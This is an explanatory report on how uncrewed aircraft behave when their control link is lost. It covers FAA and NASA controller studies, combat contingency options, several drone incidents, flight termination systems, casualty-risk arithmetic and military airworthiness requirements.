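In 2023 RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, published guidance on lost control links (DO-400). The guidance sets out actions for the aircraft, the remote pilot and air traffic control in eight phases, from preflight to post-flight. An arriving aircraft, for example, continues to the last point that controllers cleared it to, then goes to the start of the published approach and lands. If it has already joined a standard arrival route, it finishes that route first.

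The Federal Aviation Administration tested how much warning controllers need. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), ten controllers each worked 14 half-hour scenarios in a simulated high-altitude sector in the western United States. An uncrewed aircraft lost its link in 13 scenarios, and in 12 of those it later turned onto a new route. The controllers received that route either one or four minutes after the transponder signalled the loss, and the aircraft turned either two or four minutes after that. The route arrived automatically on a screen, on paper, or by voice from the remote pilot.

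Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that. The two-minute limit is a judgement, since they tested only one and four minutes. The four-minute gap is better supported, because many controllers given only two minutes were still entering the new route when the aircraft turned. Nearly all of them finished within seven minutes, though one entry took more than ten.

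The controllers' ratings were less clear. On a ten-point scale, the longer delay before the turn cut the workload due to the lost link from 5.2 to 4.6, but the overall safety rating also fell slightly, from 8.7 to 8.4. How the route was delivered made a bigger difference to the safety rating, which averaged 9.4 with automatic delivery, 8.7 with paper and 7.7 with voice. Getting the plan onto the controller's screen may therefore matter more than an extra minute or two. The scenarios were fairly easy, with only one lost link at a time and no altitude changes in the new routes.

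A jet that followed the recommendation in full could fly for six minutes without turning, covering 80 km at 800 km/h. In the experiment, the aircraft turned at a fixed point on its route, because a timer could trigger the turn almost anywhere and controllers might have to correct the flight plan several times. The four-minute wait in the state machine would suit civil airspace better if the aircraft turned at the first waypoint it reached after the wait ended.

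Fern and colleagues found less evidence that timing matters, in a simulation involving NASA's Ames Research Center. Twelve retired controllers each worked ten 17-minute runs in a busy approach sector near Los Angeles, with one drone modelled on the MQ-1 Predator. When it lost its link, the drone turned back after one minute, turned back after eight, or stayed on course. In other runs it had the oil-pressure fault and made an emergency landing, or had no fault. Aircraft came too close to each other an average of 0.46 to 0.83 times a run across these scenarios, and the differences were not statistically significant. The controllers nevertheless ranked staying on course as best for safety, efficiency and workload, followed by the late turn, the early turn and the emergency landing. All had worked in that airspace, and they averaged 25 years in approach control, so less experienced controllers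 might have struggled more.

A straight lost-link route is easy to predict, but it can still give controllers a lot of work if it crosses busy airspace. Sakakeeny and colleagues, also at NASA Ames, simulated 99 flights by an uncrewed Cessna into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, with 11 flights at ten-minute intervals on each of nine routes. They added recordings of about 4,700 real flights and counted the other aircraft that came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each simulated flight. For aircraft from the south-east, the standard lost-link procedure led straight across the busy Dallas–Fort Worth area, and the median count was six. The median was five on the ordinary flight plan and three on a detour around the area.

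These counts do not predict near misses, because the recorded aircraft could not react and real controllers would have moved them. The counts also varied widely, even on a single route, where one flight might meet no conflicting aircraft and another might meet eight.

### Choices in combat

Over enemy territory, predictability also helps the enemy. An aircraft that broadcasts code 7400 and holds its course for six minutes reveals where it is and where it is going. A combat jet therefore needs a plan that only its own side knows.

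*Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) urged the Air Force to develop "comm-out" contingency plans, or "contracts", for its uncrewed jets, like those that crewed formations already make. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, wrote the paper for the Mitchell Institute, a US research organisation that studies air power. One of her examples is a visual signal, such as a pilot rocking the wings to tell the others to rejoin. Another is a switch to an alternative plan, briefed before the flight, that uses precise timing to keep the aircraft coordinated. The objective, the rules of engagement and the briefing would limit what the aircraft could do. The paper is an early statement of the need for such plans, but it does not provide a design or specify which plan suits which situation.

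Returning to base is the obvious default because it saves the aircraft and soon takes it away from the fighting, but it lets an enemy remove a jet from the battle by jamming its link. An enemy who has watched one aircraft go home may also wait along the same route for the next, so planners can store several routes and vary the choice between flights. Stored threat data also goes out of date. The 900 km flight home in the fuel example takes about 67 minutes, in which a missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could move 45 km, perhaps to a position beside the route.

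At the end of the route, the returning jet has to get past its own side's air defences, whose crews see an aircraft approaching from enemy territory and can't contact its controller. Agreed corridors, arrival times and an encrypted identification signal reduce the risk that the crews will shoot it down, but only if they have the current plan and the jet keeps to it. A 20-minute hold could make the jet miss its arrival slot, so the plan the crews receive has to include the hold.

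Holding near the place where the link failed keeps the aircraft available if the jamming is brief. However, it burns fuel, and an aircraft circling in one place is easy to track. A planner might allow a few minutes of this in a quiet area and none within range of enemy missiles.

Rejoining the formation can overcome the jamming. In the earlier example, a jammer 20 km away drowned out a controller 200 km away. If the aircraft flies to within 2 km of its controller and the jammer is still 20 km away, the controller's signal becomes 100 times stronger than the jammer's noise. But the aircraft has to find the controller first. The controller's fighter, flying at 250 m/s, moves 60 km in four minutes, so its last reported position soon becomes useless unless the two aircraft have agreed on a meeting point. Stassis reported that two FQ-44As have flown in formation, but staying beside another aircraft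 is easier than finding one without a link. The returning aircraft could also collide with the fighter or reveal the fighter's position.

Someone in another aircraft may be able to take control when the original controller can't. This keeps a human in charge and may let the task continue. But the new controller needs to know what the uncrewed jet is doing, and may be busy with a fight of their own. There is also a risk that both controllers believe they are in control, or that neither does. Changing controllers doesn't help if the uncrewed jet's own radio is broken.

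The remaining option is to continue the assigned task. This denies the enemy an easy success, and it makes most sense for tasks that are short and hard to get wrong, such as finishing a reconnaissance leg or flying on as a decoy. Whether the aircraft may still use its weapons is a separate question. The main danger is that the situation has changed, for example because friendly forces have moved into the area or commanders have cancelled the task. Software can also carry out a task in ways its users did not expect. Penney describes industry simulations in which a swarm of autonomous aircraft bunched together on the way to a target, accepting losses on the outside to protect those in the middle. A commander might approve of that tactic, but one who objected could not have stopped it without a link.

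An aircraft can try these options in sequence. It might spend three minutes flying to an agreed meeting point, accept any authorised controller it finds there, and go home if it finds none. The order should depend partly on why the link was lost. Moving closer to the controller makes good sense if the link is jammed, but does little good if the aircraft's radio has burnt out, when going home is usually the only useful step. Since the aircraft often can't tell jamming from a radio failure, every step needs a time limit.

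### A helicopter that strayed and a jet that diverted

A US Navy test flight shows how an aircraft's lost-link behaviour can go wrong. On 2 August 2010, controllers in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after take-off. It should have returned to base, but it flew more than 30 km in the wrong direction, according to FlightGlobal (2010), and entered restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles (64 km) from the city and that controllers had no communication with it for about 20 minutes (CBS News, *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). Commanders considered shooting it down, according to AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV*.

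The Fire Scout's operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the helicopter not to follow its programmed procedures, and restricted flights while it prepared a software change. The lost-link plan may have been good, but the software did not carry it out. Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but those hours were little evidence that the lost-link software worked, because an aircraft uses it only when the link fails.

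The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet made by Northrop Grumman, landed twice on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia on 10 July 2013. On its third approach, about four miles from the deck, one of its three navigation computers failed. The computers constantly checked one another, and when the other two detected the fault, the aircraft broke off its approach and waited for instructions, according to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013). The test team sent it to a NASA airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia. The Navy's account, NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, confirms the computer error and the diversion.

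*Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) differs on one point, reporting that the aircraft was "told to abort" the landing. In both news reports, a human chose Wallops. The X-47B therefore took only the urgent steps by itself, detecting the fault and, in Nextgov's account, climbing away from the ship. Because its link was working, people could make the harder decision of where to land.

Without a link, the X-47B would have needed a stored rule for choosing between the carrier and the shore. The carrier would probably have been a poor choice even with all three computers working, because the aircraft needed precise position data, sent by radio from the ship, to land on a moving deck. If it had lost that connection too, it would not have had this data.

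## Ending a flight that cannot be recovered

If an uncrewed jet can neither follow its lost-link plan nor land, a person or a machine may have to end its flight deliberately, usually by a controlled crash, to protect people. This is called flight termination. The aircraft can do this itself by flying to a preprogrammed crash site, but only while its computers still work. Test ranges therefore often require a separate termination system that works even if the main computer, radio or power supply has failed.

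The main public guidance comes from the Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for US military test ranges. Its *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) gives the criteria, and its *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) explains the reasoning. The Council still listed both as current in September 2023 (Range Commanders Council, 2023), and neither appears to have a later edition. The criteria are advisory and cover experimental and test aircraft without airworthiness evidence, so they are only a benchmark for a certified combat jet.

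### Who can end the flight

On a test range, a range safety officer normally decides whether to end a flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires range safety staff to operate the termination console unless the range waives this rule. This keeps the decision away from the test team, who have good reason to hope the aircraft will recover.

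The Range Commanders Council's supplement suggests some grounds for sending the command: the range has lost all tracking data, it has no other way left to keep the aircraft inside its area, or the aircraft has lost its link and is not flying to its planned return point. The Fire Scout that strayed towards Washington in 2010 would have met the last condition.

The termination system should have its own antenna, receiver, signal processing and power supply, because it is most likely to be needed when something else has already failed. Suppose the aircraft's main power and a separate termination battery each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both happen on about one flight in a million. But a termination receiver that runs on the main supply would lose power whenever the aircraft does, on one flight in 1,000.

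Ranges also set a reliability target for the system of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take about 3,000 successful activations in a row. Engineers instead combine component tests, strict quality control and a reliability calculation with a design that tolerates any single fault. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard also requires that no single software fault can block termination or cause it by accident.

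Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the termination command and the action. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers about 60 m in that time. The officer's reaction time and the delay in the tracking display usually matter more. If they add five seconds, the aircraft flies another 1.25 km.

Cutting the engine may not be enough, because the jet in the earlier example could still glide 100 km from 10,000 m. A termination system for such a jet would also need to move the flight controls to make the aircraft spin or tumble. Even then, the jet would keep some forward speed, and without air resistance it would land about 11 km further on. The officer therefore has to act well before the jet reaches the edge of the range.

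### When silence is the trigger

Under command termination, the aircraft keeps flying unless it receives a signal to end the flight. With a fail-safe, the ground station transmits continuously, and the aircraft ends its own flight if the signal disappears. This covers cases where an officer wants to stop the aircraft but cannot reach it.

Early termination systems relied on a continuous radio tone, according to *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025). If the tone stopped for longer than a set time, the flight could end. That time depends on the range and the equipment.

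The termination signal is normally separate from the command link, so an aircraft can lose one and keep the other. If it loses only the command link, it can fly home under its lost-link plan while the safety officer watches and can still stop it. If it also loses the termination signal, nobody on the ground can stop it, and a fail-safe ends the flight for that reason alone.

A newer kind of system needs no signal from the ground. It compares the aircraft's position with stored boundaries and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses one. Agte and colleagues, who write mainly about missile testing, say NASA and the US Space Force use it as standard on space launches, but the other US services have not yet adopted it. It typically combines several satellite receivers with inertial sensors. Jamming the radio link does not trigger it, but a false position might trigger it or hide a real crossing.

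### The expected-casualty sum

To judge how much danger an aircraft poses to people below, range safety analysts calculate the expected number of casualties:

expected casualties = P × A × D

P is the probability of a crash, A is the area it affects and D is the population density. The Range Commanders Council's supplement adds a factor for the chance that being hit is fatal, usually set to 1, and another for the shelter that buildings provide. Leaving out the shelter factor gives a cautious estimate.

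Take a crash probability of 0.01, an affected area of 0.001 km² and 50 people per km²:

0.01 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.0005

The limit is less than one casualty per million flight hours, or 0.000001 an hour. If 0.01 is the probability of a crash in each flight hour, the casualty rate is 0.0005 an hour, or 500 times the limit. If it is the probability per flight, the rate depends on the flight's length, and for a two-hour flight it is 0.00025 an hour, or 250 times the limit. The FAA's per-flight limit of 0.0001 expected casualties applies to space launches, not aircraft.

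The Range Commanders Council based its limit partly on the record of crewed aircraft. US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours between 1980 and 1998. The supplement's limit covered only deaths, but the 2018 criteria apply the same number to deaths and serious injuries together, which makes the limit stricter.

It may be hard to prove that a new uncrewed jet crashes less often than 0.01 times an hour, a rate that would be terrible for an airliner. Under the supplement's method, 300 hours without a crash give 95% confidence that the rate is 0.01 or lower. Meeting the limit over land with 50 people per km² requires a rate below 0.00002, which would take about 150,000 hours without a crash to show. The method also assumes that the aircraft and its conditions stay the same, which may not be true of early test flights.

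The area affected by a crash depends on how the aircraft hits the ground. For an illustrative jet 9 m long with an 8 m wingspan, the supplement's formula gives roughly 80 m² for a near-vertical impact, including a buffer of about 0.3 m on every side. In a shallow crash, the jet might cover 18 m while it descends through the height of a person and then slide for 90 m. That raises the area to about 1,000 m², the 0.001 km² used above. The steep crash therefore affects about a twelfth of the area, although burning fuel or an exploding weapon could make either figure far too low.

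The crash site matters even more:

| Crash site | People per km² | Expected casualties per flight hour, P = 0.01 | Compared with the limit | Expected casualties once a crash is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared test range | 0 | 0 | Below it | 0 |
| Near-empty desert | 0.1 | 0.000001 | At the limit, so just too high | 0.0001 |
| Farmland | 50 | 0.0005 | 500 times | 0.05 |
| Town | 2,000 | 0.02 | 20,000 times | 2 |

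Once someone has decided to end the flight, P is 1, so only the last column matters. Moving the crash from the town to the farmland cuts the expected casualties from 2 to 0.05.

A damaged jet may fall on the way to a better site. Suppose it could crash at once on land with 10 people per km², with 0.01 expected casualties, or fly over the farmland to an empty site. If the jet has a 10% chance of falling during the longer flight, the expected casualties are 0.005, so flying on is safer. At 20% the two choices are equally risky, and above that crashing at once is safer.

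A termination system lowers the risk by moving the crash rather than preventing it. If it brings 999 out of every 1,000 failing aircraft down on empty ground and the remaining one falls on the farmland, expected casualties drop from 0.0005 to 0.0000005 an hour, which is half the limit. This calculation assumes that empty ground is always within reach and that the officer always acts in time.

The council also accepts containment, which means keeping the whole flight over unpopulated land. The range must then check that the aircraft's lost-link plan would keep it inside that area. If neither approach is possible, the range commander can accept a higher risk for an important test, preferably through a formal waiver before the flight.

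### A jammer as a weapon

A fail-safe that destroys an aircraft after ten seconds without a signal may protect a town near a test range, but in combat an enemy could destroy the aircraft by blocking its signal for ten seconds. If 20 such aircraft passed a jammer that cut off the signal to a quarter of them for that long, five would be lost without the enemy firing a missile. An enemy could also forge a termination command, so the receiver needs the same kind of authentication as the command link.

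The simplest remedy is to switch the fail-safe off before the aircraft enters combat. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard covers receivers whose fail-safe can be enabled and disabled by command, so the option exists on test ranges. But if the link is still jammed or the receiver is broken on the way home, nobody can switch the fail-safe back on, and the aircraft may approach friendly towns without that protection.

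A longer delay before ending the flight gives the aircraft time to fly out of the jammed area. In ten minutes at 250 m/s it covers 150 km, which may be enough to escape a single jammer. But an aircraft that is truly out of control covers the same distance, and few test ranges could contain it.

Tying the rule to location looks more promising. The jet could use the stored boundary to automatically switch the fail-safe off over enemy territory and on near friendly towns. But an otherwise healthy jet with a burnt-out termination receiver might then destroy itself when it crosses the boundary on its way home.

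Designers could avoid this by requiring a second sign of trouble, such as leaving the planned return corridor, before the aircraft ends its own flight. That check would depend on accurate navigation, and an enemy who can falsify the aircraft's position could still interfere. The US Air Force has not published the termination rules for the FQ-42A or FQ-44A, so it is unclear which of these compromises it has chosen, if any.

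### Keeping the wreckage from capture

In combat, a flight may need to be ended to protect secrets as well as people. A stealthy aircraft carries materials, sensors, software and encryption keys that an enemy would like to study, as Iran showed when it displayed a largely intact RQ-170. Making a crash safer for people on the ground may make it worse for secrecy. A parachute, for example, reduces the force of the impact but preserves the wreckage.

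Erasing the keys and software before impact is easiest because it endangers nobody. Physically destroying the aircraft is harder. A steep, fast impact breaks up more of it. An explosive charge could destroy particular components but would add a hazard for ground crews on every flight. Crashing in deep water, if the aircraft can reach it, may both keep the wreckage from the enemy and avoid harming people on the ground. Over land, planners may have to choose between an empty site that enemy troops can search and a site in friendly territory where more people live.

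### When fighters had to step in

A fighter can sometimes do the job of a missing or failed termination system. On 16 August 1956, the US Navy lost control of an F6F-5K, a Second World War fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, after it took off from Point Mugu in California. As it headed towards Los Angeles, two Air Force F-89D interceptors chased it and waited to attack until it was over less populated land.

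They fired all 208 of their unguided rockets without bringing down the drone. It eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale, cutting some power lines. The rockets did far more damage, starting fires that burned about 1,000 acres (400 hectares) and sending fragments into the town. Nobody died. The failure of the attack is well documented, but why the drone stopped responding to its controllers is much less clear.

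On 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The US Air Force said that a crewed aircraft brought the drone down in a remote northern area because it was on course to leave Afghan airspace. The drone hit a mountain, and no injuries were reported. According to later accounts, an F-15E destroyed the drone's engine with a missile, and the controllers then regained contact and steered the drone into the mountain.

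The Air Force's initial statement did not explain why the Reaper kept flying towards the border. The aircraft's lost-link plan may have failed to start or contained a bad route, or another fault may have prevented the aircraft from following it. These are inferences from the flight path.

The third case is the least certain. On 5 October 2024, a Russian S-70, a large stealthy uncrewed jet, crashed in Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Photographs of the wreckage identified the type. Video from the ground appeared to show another aircraft, most likely a Russian fighter flying with it, shooting it down. Russia did not publicly explain the loss.

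Many analysts concluded that the S-70 had stopped responding and that the fighter's pilot shot it down to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The video fits that explanation, but it does not show whether the control link had failed, or whether the trouble came from jamming, a broken radio or a software fault. If the pilot meant to prevent capture, the attempt failed, because Ukrainian forces recovered large pieces of the aircraft. The pilot could still stop the S-70 from flying further into Ukraine, but it was too late to bring it down on the Russian side of the front line.

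## How contingency behaviour is written into airworthiness requirements

A lost-link plan affects an aircraft's certification only once the developer and the airworthiness authority have written it into the certification basis. The U.S. Air Force's *AWB-004A*, an older airworthiness bulletin, describes the certification basis as the approved criteria, standards, methods of compliance and exemptions for one aircraft system. A criterion is something the authority will check, such as the response to a lost link. The standard is the level the aircraft must reach, for example starting its plan within one second of the link timeout. The method of compliance is the agreed way to show that the aircraft meets the standard, such as 200 simulated link losses followed by ten in flight. An exemption records a criterion the aircraft doesn't have to meet.

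### The Pentagon's handbook

US military engineers take most of these entries from MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of airworthiness criteria for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, 516D, came out on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026). This edition drops the separate criterion and keeps the standard and the method of compliance. It splits the methods into checks that must come before flight testing and those that can wait until operations or operational testing. A prototype on a closed range could therefore fly with part of its lost-link evidence missing.

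The previous edition, 516C, will stay in use for some time. The consultancy Dayton Aerospace, in its industry guide *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), expected existing contracts to stay on 516C and new ones to adopt 516D, with no mixing of the two. The FQ-42A and FQ-44A first flew before 516D existed and won production contracts just after it appeared. The Air Force has not published the certification basis for either aircraft. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follow 516C.

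The Department of Defense's handbook, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, is guidance and cannot be cited as a requirement, according to the catalogue entry for edition 516C. An earlier edition, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2008), states that if someone does cite it as a requirement, the contractor does not have to comply. The binding document is the certification basis, which engineers produce by tailoring the handbook to one aircraft.

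The handbook's 2008 edition set out rules for tailoring its criteria to an aircraft. Engineers were to mark each criterion as applicable or not and record their reasons for leaving any out. They could add measurable values to an applicable criterion but could not delete or weaken it. They were also to write new criteria for anything the handbook did not fully cover. The handbook's criteria were qualitative, so a word such as "acceptable" had no fixed meaning until the programme office defined it for that aircraft.

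That edition also allowed lighter criteria for an expendable uncrewed aircraft because it carries no crew, but the danger to other people and to property still counted. Its chapters are divided by engineering discipline, and 516C kept that arrangement. The evidence for one lost-link plan would therefore probably be spread across several chapters, including flight control, avionics, system safety and computer resources, and somebody has to check that it is consistent.

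Large uncrewed aircraft go through the standard Air Force airworthiness process, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020). Under the bulletin, the control station is part of the system even when it is aboard another aircraft, so the equipment an F-22 pilot uses to control an FQ-44A would presumably fall within the assessment. Satellite networks are not part of the system, but the assessment must consider their delays, error rates and availability.

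### NATO's requirements for a lost link

NATO's *STANAG 4671* deals with lost links more directly. It is an airworthiness code for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other aircraft, and NATO based it on European rules for small civil aeroplanes. The active edition is *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019). The paragraph numbers and details in this table come from the first edition (2009), and the current wording may differ.

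| Subject | What the applicant has to show | What remains to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Link-loss strategy (1613) | An approved strategy in the flight manual, an automatic attempt to regain the link, and an alert that the crew can both see and hear | How long the attempt may last, and what the aircraft does afterwards |
| Link design (1603) | No single failure can lead to a "hazardous" event or worse | Which failures engineers must consider |
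| Range and delay (1607, 1611) | Stated range and delay, continuous monitoring, and no unsafe condition caused by delay | The required availability and the monitoring rate |
| Antenna blocking (1615) | Enough signal for safe operation in every attitude within the design limits, with a warning before the aircraft blocks its own antenna | The signal margin |
| Emergency recovery (1412) | A termination system, a recovery procedure or both, effective throughout the flight envelope and protected against accidental use | Which to use, and where the aircraft comes down |

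This code classes a controlled crash that destroys the aircraft as "hazardous", even if it is not likely to kill anyone. The link-design requirement therefore allows a single radio failure to send the aircraft home, but not to force it into a crash, even a well-planned one on empty ground.

The link-loss paragraph is much looser. It requires the aircraft to try to regain contact within a "short reasonable time", but gives no number and does not specify whether the aircraft should hold, return or continue its task. This makes sense for a code that covers many kinds of drone, but it means that two compliant aircraft could behave quite differently.

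The first edition of NATO's airworthiness requirements is less demanding on emergency recovery than US test-range guidance. It requires any electrical power for the recovery function to come from the aircraft's most reliable supply, with automatic switching to a battery if the main generators fail. The ranges prefer a termination system that has its own supply from the start. NATO also doesn't allow the recovery requirement to be met by blowing up the whole aircraft in flight.

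The code's biggest gaps for a combat jet are the subjects it leaves out. The 2019 edition excludes the security of the command link against wilful interference, so it does not cover jamming. It also excludes weapons release, supersonic flight and "non-deterministic flight", in which the aircraft's path is not set in advance or the crew can't predict its actions. NATO expects national authorities to deal with these subjects separately.

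Australia's military aviation regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, accepts Edition 3 of the code, with additions, in its *Certified Category UAS*. It also warns there that, as of about 2021, designers and authorities had made little use of the code, so it lacked a proven safety record. The regulator accepts automated contingency logic under the code because designers program it in advance and its actions are predictable. Non-deterministic flight needs extra requirements only where it could harm airworthiness.

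By that test, a state machine with stored routes and timers fits within the code, but a machine-learning program that plans its own route home might not, even if its routes were usually better. For armed drones, the Australian guidance also recommends considering extra safeguards on weapon release and a predetermined safe state for weapons when the link is lost.

### Severity, probability and software control

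US military programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, to decide how much a failure matters. Engineers place each hazard in one of four severity categories and estimate how likely the resulting accident is, and the two together give a risk level. The numbers below come from the standard's example scale, which a programme can replace with its own.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
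|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 0.01 to 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.001 to 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the American definition, an accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million. The loss of a jet worth more than that would be catastrophic even if it crashed in an empty desert. Under NATO's code, the same crash would be hazardous if it was controlled and unlikely to kill anyone. Because the American category covers financial loss as well as deaths, a programme needs to record which of the two put a hazard there.

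The probabilities also need a unit. The scale would class a rate of 0.0001 accidents per flight hour as remote, but over an illustrative service life of 2,000 hours the chance of at least one accident is about 18%, which it would class as frequent. Measuring per service life instead of per flight hour would therefore raise the same aircraft's risk level for a catastrophic accident from serious to high.

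MIL-STD-882E handles software differently, because past experience is a poor guide to how often a particular program will fail. It ranks each software function by its control over hazardous equipment. The highest category is autonomous control, where no person or other safeguard can step in to prevent an accident. The second is semi-autonomous control, which leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. In the third, the software issues a command but something else must complete it. In the fourth, the software only informs a decision, and in the fifth, it has no effect on safety.

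This ranking and the severity of the hazard determine how closely engineers must examine the software. For the most critical functions they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. One level down, they can leave out the code analysis.

Losing the control link can move software up this ranking. Suppose a controller can normally correct a navigation function's errors before they cause a critical accident. Without the link the controller can't intervene, so unless the aircraft has another safeguard, the function becomes autonomous and engineers have to analyse its code as well. They should therefore classify contingency software as if the link were down, because that is the only time it has to work.

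### The 2021 safety precepts

MIL-STD-882E covers every kind of military system, so the Department of Defense has added guidance for uncrewed ones in its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). The guide's general rules, called precepts, are recommendations, but programmes should document any departure from them, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should approve any departure that increases it.

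The precept closest to a lost-link requirement recommends that the system move to a preconfigured safe state after a failure that affects safety. The guide defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the current mode and environment. Its example is an armed weapon, which is unsafe during transport but counts as safe while the system is engaging a target. Circling can likewise be safe over the sea and unsafe within range of enemy missiles, so a certification basis that requires only "a safe state" leaves largely open what the aircraft must do when it loses its link.

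Other precepts cover who may control the aircraft. It should obey only valid commands from an authorised operator, and its design should prevent anyone from subverting that control. During a handover, one operator should keep positive control throughout. An operator should also be able to take control or abort the mission, but only where "appropriate and feasible". An operator can do neither once the link is lost, so these precepts do little to govern an aircraft already out of contact.

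The guide also recommends letting the operator set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. A change helps only if the aircraft confirms it before the link fails. Another precept is to treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state. Ground crews should therefore be careful around a jet that has flown home without a link, because its last report may be an hour old.

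Some of the precepts on weapons aim to prevent accidental firing and shots at friendly or unintended targets. Another recommends that a weapon fire only with human consent, or with the consent of the controlling person or software under criteria an operator has set or verified. Autonomous functions should also select and engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. The guide does not change the Pentagon's separate policy on autonomy in weapons.

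### From "return safely" to something testable

Nobody could test the requirement "The aircraft shall return safely after lost link" because it doesn't define when the link is lost, how soon the aircraft must react or where it should return to. It also seems to forbid a diversion, which may be the safest choice.

A testable requirement needs a trigger, a deadline, a list of permitted states and any exclusions. The examples below use the states from the lost-link plan described earlier and a 16-second timeout. The numbers are illustrative.

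| Requirement | Trigger | Deadline | Permitted behaviour | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the plan | No valid message for 16 seconds | 1 second | Wait, regain signal, stored route, hold, land, divert or planned crash | Aircraft on the ground |
| Save enough fuel | Link lost, and fuel down to the amount needed to get home | 5 seconds | Stored route, land or divert | Engine failure |
| Keep to the route | Aircraft flying the stored route | Continuous | Stay within 1 km of the planned line | Avoiding a collision, or navigation checks that disagree |
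| Return control | Valid messages resume after the link is lost | None | Continue the plan until the pilot takes control | None |

A single flight recording can show that the aircraft has broken one of these rules. If the last valid message arrived at 12:00:00 and the plan started at 12:00:18, the aircraft was a second late.

Exclusions need care because each one removes a case from the test. The route requirement, for example, does not apply when the navigation checks disagree, which false satellite signals might cause. The certification basis therefore needs another requirement for that case, such as switching to inertial navigation within two seconds and staying at least 20 km from any border. Otherwise an aircraft could cross a border and still meet every requirement.

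### Writing the trigger in timed logic

Even a careful sentence can hide an ambiguity. Engineers can avoid this by writing the requirement in a timed logic, a notation with exact symbols for "always" and "within so many seconds". The first rule in the table becomes

□( □[0,T] ¬v → ◇[T,T+1] c )

In this formula, v means that a valid message arrives, and c means that the aircraft is in an approved contingency state. □ means "always", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then" and ◇ means "at some moment". The numbers in square brackets are seconds, counted from the moment under consideration. The whole formula means that whenever no valid message arrives for T seconds, the aircraft enters an approved contingency state within one second.

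The formula resolves a case that the sentence leaves unclear. If T is 16 seconds and a message arrives 16.5 seconds after the last one, the aircraft must enter a contingency state even though the link is back, because the silence lasted longer than T. This matches ICAO's rule that a pilot must act before normal control resumes.

If the definition of v counts every authenticated heartbeat, the rule does not detect a failed downlink. A better definition counts only heartbeats that acknowledge a recent report from the aircraft.

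The formula also permits some behaviour that nobody wants. Once messages resume, it no longer requires anything, so the aircraft could return to its mission without the pilot's approval. A second rule prevents this:

□( c → (c W p) )

In this rule, c means that the aircraft is in a contingency state, p means that the pilot takes control, and W means "until, if that ever happens". An aircraft in a contingency state must therefore remain in one until the pilot takes over. It may still move from waiting to holding or landing, because these are all contingency states.

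An aircraft that spent every flight circling in a contingency state would satisfy both formulas. The certification basis therefore also needs a rule against starting the contingency plan without a reason, such as a timeout, a pilot's declaration or another fault. Writing these rules precisely gives testers something definite to check, though it doesn't prove that the software meets them.

### How jamming changes the hazard rate

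Even correctly written contingency software may sometimes fail. The rate at which an aircraft loses its link and then fails to carry out its plan is

hazard rate = link losses per hour × probability that the contingency behaviour fails

The figures here are illustrative. If an aircraft loses its link 0.1 times per flight hour and its contingency behaviour has a 0.001 probability of failing each time, the hazard rate is 0.0001 per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours. If jamming raises link losses to two per hour, the hazard rate rises to 0.002 per hour.

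| Condition | Link losses per hour | Chance that the plan fails | Hazard rate per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| Jamming | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 500 hours |
| Jamming with false navigation signals | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 hours |
| Jamming with a more reliable plan | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |

The first two rows describe the same aircraft, but its hazard rate is 20 times higher under jamming. If the worst credible result is catastrophic, this increase raises the risk from serious to high on the example scale, applied per flight hour. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the service's acquisition chief must then decide whether to accept the risk, instead of the official in charge of a group of programmes. The rates measure how often contingency behaviour fails, so the casualty calculation must also account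 for where the aircraft comes down.

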